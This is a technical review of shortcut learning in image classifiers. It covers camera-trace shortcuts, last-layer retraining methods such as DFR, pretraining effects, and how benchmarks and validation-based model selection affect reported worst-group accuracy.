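Many classifiers now start from someone else's pretrained encoder, often trained with a contrastive loss, and can inherit its shortcuts. CLIP, for example, learns to match each image with its caption among many others. Anything in the image that helps identify the caption lowers the loss, including traces people can't see.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers selected three subsets of 6.4 million images in which the link between camera settings and caption topic was weak, typical or strong, and trained encoders on them with CLIP's loss. The stronger the link, the more the camera interfered with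 recognition of what the picture showed, and the less accurate the encoder was. The problem is not specific to contrastive training, since encoders trained on ordinary class labels also became more sensitive to JPEG compression as the researchers strengthened its link with the label.

Their measure of interference, which they call distraction, uses a classifier that labels a test image by its nearest neighbours. They measure its accuracy once when the images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image, and once when the images of all other classes do. The difference between the two accuracies is zero if compression has no influence.

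To correct a finished encoder, they leave it unchanged and add a linear layer f after it. They alternate between training a linear classifier to predict the JPEG setting from f(x), where x is the encoder's original representation of an image, and training f on a loss with three terms:

- one keeps f(x) close to x;
- a contrastive term pushes apart the representations of images with the same JPEG setting;
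- an adversarial term pushes the classifier towards giving every JPEG setting the same probability.

Like Correct-N-Contrast, the contrastive term uses negatives that share the shortcut's value with the anchor. But it has no positives and ignores the class, so it also pushes apart two images of dogs with the same compression. The shortcut labels require no annotation here, because the researchers compress the images themselves. If they assign the compression settings at random, compression is independent of the class, and the correction can enforce outright independence from compression without penalising the core feature.

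Stojnić and colleagues compared this correction with stronger augmentation during training (random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring). The results below are for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Lower is better in every column except the first.

| | Class accuracy | JPEG setting predicted | Distraction, JPEG | Distraction, resizing | Distraction, camera type |
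|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Linear correction | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The correction removed most of the distraction from compression and lowered accuracy by one point. It also reduced the distraction from resizing and camera type, although it used only JPEG labels, so the encoder probably represents these traces in similar ways. Much of the information remained, since a linear classifier could still identify the JPEG setting in 31.2% of images, compared with 17% by chance. In a test on another encoder, the contrastive and adversarial terms both contributed, so the contrastive term accounts for only part of the effect.

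This shortcut would be difficult to infer from a first model's errors. Accuracy changed by only 2.7 points even when the researchers arranged the compression to help or mislead the classifier, so most of the classifier's ordinary mistakes must have other causes.

The correction often improved the accuracy of pretrained encoders on unusual test images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. Gains were largest for the encoders most sensitive to camera traces, while DINOv2, among the least sensitive, sometimes got worse. The traces can also be useful, since encoders trained with a strong link between compression and class were better at telling generated images from real photographs. A correction that helps an object classifier could therefore harm a detector of generated images built on the same encoder.

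## Retraining only the last layer, and starting from pretrained features

Like the correction that Stojnić and colleagues used against camera traces, deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves a finished encoder unchanged. It replaces only the last layer, the linear classifier that turns a representation into a label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe the procedure as follows:

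1. Train a network with ERM on the confounded training set.
2. Take a held-out set with shortcut labels and subsample its groups to equal size.
3. Compute the representations of these images and rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the representation, with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero).
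5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

The validation set of Waterbirds has 133 waterbirds on each background, so each draw contains 532 images, while a ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 coordinates. A linear classifier can fit so few images in many ways. The L1 penalty narrows the choice, and without it worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune. Retraining more layers on the same images didn't help. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers and 35.6% after retraining the whole network from scratch.

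The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy at training proportions.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| DFR, held-out images | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| DFR, training images reused | 90.2% / 97.0% | 80.7% / 90.6% |
| DFR, counterexamples saved for the last layer | 89.9% / 94.3% | 89.0% / 91.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |

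DFR with held-out images did about as well as Group DRO, but on Waterbirds it had the advantage of training on validation images that Group DRO used only to choose its settings. The validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. When DFR had to take its balanced set from the training data, it scored slightly below Group DRO on Waterbirds. Its main advantage is therefore speed, since fitting a new last layer takes minutes.

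Reusing training images to fit the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 7.6 points. The encoder has already fitted the counterexamples in those images, so it represents them differently from new ones, and a last layer fitted to them works less well on new images. In the fourth row, the researchers kept counterexamples (on CelebA, only the blond men) out of the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer. On CelebA, the first-stage network scored 21.7% on the worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 89.0%. On Waterbirds, holding back the counterexamples made no difference.

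### What ordinary training has already learned

These results suggest that ERM learns the core feature but gives it too little weight in the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by showing a Waterbirds network the same birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% achieved by a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any counterexamples reached 94% on grey backgrounds, although it scored 38.4% on ordinary test images.

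They also found that the network's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If a waterbird adds 2 to the waterbird score and a land background subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network predicts "landbird". Halving the background's weight raises the total to 0.5, which corrects the prediction without changing the encoder.

Networks can also use the foreground as a shortcut. When the researchers made the background the label and the bird the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. The network had learned to recognise backgrounds well, but was less accurate when birds were present.

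The claim is weaker when the shortcut always matches the label. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore the harder half of a stacked image. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with a zero or a one in the top half as the shortcut. With a perfect correlation, ERM scored 0% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer recovered high accuracy if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

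Even the successful cases don't prove that ERM had learned the core feature. As a control, the researchers trained an encoder on the top digits alone and then fitted a last layer to complete images. It reached 92.5% with digits in the bottom half, 92.1% with clothing and 61.4% with photographs. For clothing and photographs, it did about as well as an encoder trained on complete images with a perfect correlation. Features that distinguish a zero from a one evidently help with other simple shapes too. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the encoders trained on complete images did better than the control in all three cases, so they had learned something about the core feature.

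Recovery is also harder when the correlation is stronger. On Zhang and colleagues' five-colour version of Colored MNIST, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% at a correlation of 95%, and from 0% to 80.4% at 99.5%. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. The held-out digits had random colours, so about 80% of them were counterexamples, a far larger share than in most real validation sets.

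In principle, DFR can also work when the core feature is noisier than the shortcut. Learning the bird's shape as well as the background lowers the network's loss, even if the background outweighs the shape in every prediction. A last layer fitted to balanced data could then rely on the shape. Waterbirds and CelebA don't test this case.

### Does robust training improve the representation?

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare the features learned by different training methods. They trained networks with ERM, class reweighting, group reweighting and Group DRO, then fitted a new last layer to each on the same balanced data. If robust training produces a better representation of the core feature, its advantage should remain after the last layer is replaced.

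On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6%, but with new last layers they scored 91.1% and 90.0%. After last-layer retraining, no robust method beat ERM by more than one or two points across four image datasets and two text datasets. The best Group DRO networks gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their original one was already close to optimal.

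Early stopping and weight decay, which matter a lot for Group DRO, also seem to affect mainly the last layer. Group DRO networks trained for too long often did badly on the worst group, but DFR could largely correct this. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained and the highest afterwards. A network that has memorised its counterexamples can therefore still represent the core feature well.

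This experiment covers methods that reweight images in the loss, but not contrastive learning or the independence penalties, which act on the representation directly. It also measures only whether the core feature is readable, so the shortcut may remain. A linear classifier could still identify the background from the representations of an ERM network for Waterbirds, with 91.4% accuracy on its worst group. As *BiasFlow* (2026) points out, high worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that an encoder ignores the shortcut.

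### The effect of pretraining

The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of training method. The table gives worst-group accuracy after DFR for several encoders. The ResNet-50 results come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the ConvNeXt results from Izmailov and colleagues. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, here pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The ConvNeXt models in the table differ somewhat in size and pretraining.

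| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained only on the dataset | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained and fine-tuned | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained only | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained and fine-tuned | 97.2% | 92.2% |

A ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with only a new last layer. When the same architecture was trained from scratch on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, it learned too little about birds for DFR to make up the difference. Almost all the information about the core feature therefore comes from ImageNet, and ImageNet-22k includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds. When Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned one ConvNeXt on Waterbirds, its score after DFR rose only from 94.0% to 94.3%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns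 features. CelebA is a better test because it has enough images for a network to learn hair colour without pretraining, and fine-tuning on it helped every encoder they tried.

The researchers compared 78 networks on each of these two datasets and 40 on each of two others, one of satellite images and one of chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose almost linearly with average accuracy, where the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, followed the same trend as convolutional networks.

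Without DFR, a better encoder did not guarantee higher worst-group accuracy. With ERM alone, a large ConvNeXt reached 88.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, but no network exceeded 51% on that of CelebA. Pretraining improves the representation of the core feature, but ERM still fits the last layer to confounded data.

### When a new last layer is not enough

A last layer can only reweight the features the encoder provides. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network rely on object shape instead of texture. On images where the two conflicted, the original network followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The new last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%.

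The core feature can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

Even when both features reach the last layer, a single coordinate may respond to both. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

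| | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. Some of the remaining coordinates responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. No choice of weights can separate the two features within such a coordinate. This evidence comes from maps of the image regions that activate a coordinate, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

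The accuracies are hard to interpret as a test of shortcut removal. The paper reports an improvement from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst under ERM, but the lowest score after DFR is 77.7%. Pasted patches also had almost no effect on the ERM network's accuracy for malignant lesions, so its errors there may be due mainly to the small number of malignant images, which balancing the labels would address. After DFR, pasted patches made malignant lesions easier to recognise, so the new last layer may have learned that a pasted patch indicates cancer.

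A very small balanced set also causes problems. On CelebA, fitting the regression on a single draw gave a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, while averaging over three draws gave 88.6%. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), which proposes a related correction, also reports better results with a larger and more varied held-out set.

### Retraining with fewer labels

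LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how balanced the held-out set has to be. They kept its size fixed and replaced some of the counterexamples with images that followed the shortcut. On average across four datasets, using a quarter of the counterexamples in the fully balanced set achieved 67% of the gain over ERM. In CelebA, this meant 23 blond men alongside 161 blond women. On Waterbirds, the results became inconsistent with fewer than ten counterexamples.

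They then balanced only the class labels, which removes the need for shortcut labels when fitting the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned last layer, random images | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned last layer, images with disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% |
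| DFR, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% |

The Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each bird type on land and on water, so balancing the two classes also balances all four groups, and class balancing appears to match DFR there. In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of the blond people are men, so balancing the classes does not balance the groups, and class balancing fell 13 points short of DFR.

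The fifth row shows selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). It compares the finished ERM network with a copy saved early in training, selects the held-out images on which their predictions differ most, and uses labels for only those images. It then adjusts the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one. SELF needed labels for less than 3% of the held-out set, and for as few as 20 images. Choosing its settings still required shortcut labels on a separate validation set.

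Disagreement between the two networks can reveal counterexamples whichever network relies more on the shortcut, an advantage over the errors that Just Train Twice uses. On a text dataset where worst-group accuracy fell during training, SELF scored 79.1% with disagreement and 65.8% with the early network's errors. On CelebA, however, adjusting the last layer on random images already gave 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs. Much of the improvement on CelebA may therefore come from a small adjustment on balanced classes rather than from finding counterexamples.

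LaBonte and colleagues also tried a version that used no extra data or shortcut labels, even for choosing settings. They trained the network on 95% of the training set and fitted a class-balanced last layer to the other 5%. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on the full set, although both parts had the same shortage of counterexamples. The method lowered accuracy on the text dataset MultiNLI, probably because training the network there needed all the data. The reason for the gains was unclear. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* considers the hypothesis that held-out representations are less tightly clustered than those of the training images, so gradient descent finds a more robust boundary. It recommends a more group-balanced held-out set where full shortcut labels are too expensive.

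Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, instead search the representation for the shortcut itself. If a network calls both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", whatever the two representations share is a candidate. The method has two stages:

1. For each label, collect held-out images that the network assigns to it, both correctly and incorrectly. Find a small set of directions such that the part of each representation along them is enough to produce the same prediction, while staying close to the full representation.
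2. Fit the last layer by minimising L_ori / L_spu, where L_ori is the loss on the full representations and L_spu is the loss when the last layer sees only the part along those directions.

A high L_spu means the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. But L_spu would be even higher if the last layer used the shortcut in reverse, treating water as a sign of a landbird, so L_ori has to prevent this.

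The comparison below uses no shortcut labels for training or for choosing settings. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also refits the last layer, giving more weight to images that the first network gets wrong. The CheXpert task is to distinguish X-rays with findings from those without, with groups defined by race and sex.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
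| ERM | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| New last layer, class labels only | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| AFR | 88.7% | 77.8% | 72.4% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

The paper labels the second row "DFR", but it lacks the group balancing that defines DFR, which explains why its CelebA score is so far below 88%. ShortcutProbe was clearly better than the alternatives only on CelebA. On CheXpert, even using random directions worked better than leaving out L_spu, so finding the shortcut cannot account for the whole effect. ShortcutProbe also needs held-out images. With training images it gained very little on Waterbirds, because the network made too few errors on them to reveal which features it was relying on.

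### Current encoders and vision-language models

Larger encoders do not always depend less on backgrounds. *A²* (2026) tested DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels, on Spawrious, where the task is to recognise dog breeds and the shortcut is the location. On a hard version of the test, a baseline reached 80.2% accuracy with the 21-million-parameter encoder and 72.6% with the 1.1-billion-parameter one. The paper argues that smaller encoders of this kind are better at locating the object. DFR scored 86.1% with a small vision transformer and 90.1% with a medium-sized one, though it also used group labels.

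How the last layer uses the representation still matters for such encoders. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) transforms the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This should reduce the advantage of a shortcut that accounts for a large share of the variance, like the one multiplied by ten in Puli and colleagues' model. Whitening improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. On CelebA, with a vision transformer pretrained without labels, it did no better than rescaling each coordinate separately.

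Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify an image zero-shot, by comparing it with a written description of each class, or serve as encoders for a new last layer. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), AFR on a CLIP encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on Waterbirds, almost the same as the 88.7% that Zheng and colleagues measured for AFR with ResNet-50, so pretraining on captions did not remove the problem. The paper's own method, which makes CLIP's representations less sensitive to the background, did better than all the baselines and worked almost as well when the training data contained no counterexamples.

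Many new methods still use older encoders. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in all its experiments, and reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.3% for DFR and 91.6% for Group DRO. The gains from new methods may be smaller with a stronger encoder, since DFR alone reaches 97.2% with ConvNeXt.

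Models that answer free-form questions about images also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a spurious correlation, and tested 15 vision-language models on them. All scored below 38% accuracy. We can infer little from this figure about how often such errors occur, because the researchers selected the questions for their difficulty, and newer models may do better. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, so targeted training still helped models already trained on very large collections of images and text.

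## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

A ConvNeXt with a new last layer beats almost every specialised method in the earlier tables, but mostly because it starts from a better encoder. Separate papers use different encoders, amounts of tuning and labels for choosing settings, and any of these differences can affect scores more than the method does. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that four research teams measured for ERM and Just Train Twice.

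| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | 47.2% | 81.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.8% | 47.7% | 81.5% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 85.6% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, with shortcut labels | 69.1% | 72.0% | 62.6% | 70.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, without | 69.1% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

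Just Train Twice beats ERM by 14 points on Waterbirds in the paper that introduced it, but by 0.1 in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. On CelebA, the difference ranges from 34 points in favour of Just Train Twice to 9 points against it. A new method that scored 84% on Waterbirds would be well above most of these ERM results but slightly below one of them.

The encoder has an equally large effect. Yang and colleagues trained one vision transformer architecture on Waterbirds, starting from several sets of pretrained weights. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was 39.6% for weights pretrained on captioned web images and 82.7% for weights pretrained on Instagram pictures with hashtags. Even with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, ERM scored 69.1% in their main comparison and 76.5% in their pretraining comparison.

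Papers that propose new methods often mix published results with their own runs of older methods. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, runs the older methods itself only where it has no published numbers. The same method name can also refer to different procedures in different tables. That paper lists EIIL among the methods that need shortcut labels on validation data, but *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) runs EIIL without any shortcut labels and follows it with Group DRO instead of IRM. Similarly, DFR normally balances groups, but Zheng and colleagues gave it only class labels.

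### The four kinds of shift in *Change is Hard*

Yang and colleagues removed most of these differences in their 2023 benchmark. They trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained the model again with the best combination, using three random seeds. The methods include ERM, Group DRO, Just Train Twice, DFR, IRM, an MMD penalty and many corrections for unequal class sizes, but no contrastive or adversarial method.

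The benchmark covers more than shortcuts. Its subject is subpopulation shift, where groups occur in different proportions in training and in use. Yang and colleagues describe an image x by a core feature x_core and an attribute a, such as the background, and split the prediction into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

They assume that the first factor stays the same in use. Bias in the other two gives four kinds of shift:

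- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a particular label in training but not in use. This is the shortcut problem.
- Attribute imbalance: some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalisation: some attribute values never occur in training, or never with a particular label, but do occur in use.

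In the earlier example of a noisy core feature, the bird's shape matches the label in 80% of images and the background matches it in 95%. If the shape indicates a waterbird but the background is land, the second factor is 0.22 for "waterbird" and 4.1 for "landbird", which is enough to change the prediction to "landbird". But if the core feature determines the label, as in Waterbirds, the second factor is always 1 for the true label, so the formula doesn't explain why ERM fails there.

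Most real datasets combine several kinds of shift. The table gives worst-group accuracy on six of the image datasets when no method has shortcut labels for training or for choosing settings. Methods that need groups use the classes as groups, so Group DRO and DFR balance only the classes. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the shortcut. NICO++ contains 60 kinds of object in six contexts, and some combinations of object and context are missing from the training data.

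| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Attribute imbalance | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class imbalance | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute generalisation | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 82.1% | 68.6% | 41.7% | 35.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 82.6% | 64.9% | 60.4% | 30.6% |
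| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 31.1% |
| New last layer, classes balanced | 76.3% | 69.6% | 83.1% | 68.1% | 74.6% | 33.3% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 81.4% | 67.1% | 75.8% | 38.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods outperformed ERM fairly consistently under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They found little improvement under attribute imbalance and none under attribute generalisation.

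The evidence on spurious correlation is weaker than this suggests, because Waterbirds and CelebA also have class imbalance. On MetaShift, which has only a spurious correlation, the best method beat ERM by 3 points. On CheXpert, where the attributes barely predict the label, DFR gained 34 points. Much of the progress without shortcut labels may therefore come from balancing classes. DFR's high score on Waterbirds probably comes from the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, as in the experiments of LaBonte and colleagues.

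The researchers also balanced the training of the encoder and of the last layer separately. Balancing the last layer added 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did not help under attribute imbalance or attribute generalisation. Balancing the encoder's training helped only under attribute imbalance, by 1.1 points. These results agree with Izmailov and colleagues that ERM learns adequate features when the problem is a shortcut. Yang and colleagues argue that ERM does not learn adequate features under every shift, but a gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence for that.

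In a separate test, the researchers gave the methods shortcut labels and picked each method's best run by its worst-group accuracy on the test set. The scores therefore show the best each method could do rather than the accuracy a user should expect. LISA, which is new to this comparison, trains on blends of two images that share a label or an attribute.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% |
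| IRM | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| MMD | 83.9% | 24.4% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 90.4% |

IRM barely improved on ERM on CelebA, and its gain on Waterbirds was about as large as the variation between ERM runs. The MMD penalty helped a lot on Waterbirds but hurt badly on CelebA. The conflict between an unweighted penalty and accurate prediction doesn't explain this difference, because the label and shortcut are more strongly correlated on Waterbirds, where the conflict should be worse. Simple reweighting did at least as well as Group DRO on both datasets.

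### How shortcut labels return through validation

Just Train Twice uses no shortcut labels in training, but its published results still depend on them. A typical experiment works as follows:

1. Train the method with many combinations of settings, and save the network after each pass through the data.
2. Use shortcut labels to sort the validation images into groups.
3. Measure the accuracy of every saved network on each group, and record the lowest.
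4. Keep the network whose lowest accuracy is highest, and report its score on the test set.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings on Waterbirds, with up to 360 passes through the training data each, for up to 18,000 candidate models per method. The shortcut labels determine which candidate is reported, although they are never used to compute gradients.

Suppose blond men make up 1% of a validation set. One network correctly classifies 40% of them and 96% of everyone else, for an average accuracy of 95.4%. Another correctly classifies 85% of them and 93% of everyone else, for an average of 92.9%, and its accuracy is at least 85% on every group. Someone without shortcut labels who selects by average accuracy would keep the first network, while someone who can see the groups would keep the second. Both could truthfully say that they trained without shortcut labels, even though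 the second person used group labels to choose a network.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over their two image and two text datasets.

| | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
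| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

When the validation data had no shortcut labels, Just Train Twice did worse than ERM. Group subsampling lost the least accuracy and moved from second place to first, perhaps because its accuracy changes little during long training, so stopping at a poor point does less harm. Only class subsampling lost over 20 points, although Yang and colleagues cite this experiment for a loss of that size.

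Recent papers still choose models this way, though some say so explicitly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method it compares uses group information to select the final model. *Peel, Don't Whack* found that the official code for the method Sebra decides when to stop training using worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. The paper therefore reports Sebra's result both with this stopping rule and after the last training pass.

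### Worst-class accuracy as a substitute

Someone with only class labels can choose the network with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Across all 12 datasets, Yang and colleagues found that this rule gave worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below an oracle's, while choosing by overall accuracy gave a shortfall of 10.2 points. Choosing by worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 rules on 10 of the datasets. The worst rule was to choose the network whose confidence best matched its accuracy, which gave a shortfall of 17.9 points.

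This is good evidence for preferring worst-class accuracy to average accuracy, but worst-class accuracy does not directly measure reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the classes are equally common and the validation set keeps a 95% correlation between bird and background. A network that uses only the background is right on 95% of each class, while one that uses only the bird might be right on 85%, so selection by worst-class accuracy favors the background network. If the validation set instead has equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds, the background network scores 50% on each class and is not selected.

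The Waterbirds validation set is balanced in this way, and the worst-class accuracy rule lost only 0.8 points there. But building that set required knowing the backgrounds, so shortcut labels contributed to the result even though the rule didn't use them. The rule lost 5.0 points on CelebA, where the validation set keeps the training correlation. It lost 6.9 on CXRMultisite, which combines two X-ray collections so that 90% of pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of healthy patients from the other. Every rule without shortcut labels lost at least 6 points on that dataset. These figures vary a lot between models, but they suggest that worst-class accuracy works least well when the validation set has the same shortcut as the training set, as it usually does in practice.

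### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, later questioned whether results on such datasets can be averaged into one ranking. They compared the published rankings of Yang and colleagues across datasets and found that, with shortcut labels, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

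Part of this disagreement is probably noise. NICO++ has about 350 groups with at most 50 test images each, so its worst-group accuracy depends on very few images. DFR had the highest score on NICO++ in the comparison without shortcut labels.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar difficulties should rank methods similarly. To measure the difficulty, they train one network with ERM and one with a loss that gives each group equal weight, and compute

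K = log [ P(labels of the worst test group | images, reweighted network) / P(the same labels | images, ERM network) ]

K is high when reweighting makes the network much better at predicting the worst group. K was 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds, 0.18 on MetaShift and −0.47 on NICO++. Replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey lowered K, as it should if K measures shortcut difficulty. The image dataset ImageNetBG met none of the three requirements, and the text dataset MultiNLI failed the third.

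K is better understood as a measure of how much balancing helps than as the difficulty that a spurious correlation causes, which is how Bell and colleagues interpret it. Reweighting can help a small group for reasons other than a spurious correlation. CheXpert has a K of 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds, although its label and attributes are almost independent. K is still useful because researchers can compute it before trying more complicated methods, but they need shortcut labels to do so.

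They then reran 22 methods with the code of Yang and colleagues, choosing settings on validation data instead of the test set. LISA now came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%, so DFR, which originally scored 91.0%, must have scored below that. Group DRO, reweighting, resampling and retraining the last layer on balanced data scored high most consistently across datasets.

For a new dataset, they recommend computing K, finding the benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. This rule gave the best or joint best result on five of the eight datasets they tested, but the margins were small. On average, it did about 0.3 points better than always using Group DRO and about 0.5 points worse than always using resampling. These results better support the advice of Idrissi and colleagues to try simple balancing first.

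### A 2026 comparison with contrastive and adversarial training

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) includes methods that Yang and colleagues left out. It compares ERM with Group DRO, DFR, resampling, the contrastive method FSCL, the adversarial method LAFTR and several others on seven image datasets. Six of the datasets concern differences between people, such as age or skin type, and the seventh is Waterbirds.

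They put unusual effort into the ERM baseline. They plot each ERM network's accuracy on one group against its accuracy on the other. The ideal point is the best accuracy any network reached on each group, and they keep the network closest to it. If three networks score 95% and 70%, 92% and 80%, and 88% and 82%, the ideal point is 95% and 82%, and the second network is closest. For every other method, they first look for networks that beat this baseline on both groups, and choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap between the groups. If there are none, they look for networks that raise accuracy on the worse-off group but lower it on the better-off one.

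Many of the specialised methods did not reliably beat ERM under this procedure, but a combination of data augmentations consistently reduced the gap without lowering accuracy. For ERM, the choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights mattered most, while weight decay mattered less. This finding concerns ERM, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results showing that Group DRO and reweighting depend on weight decay.

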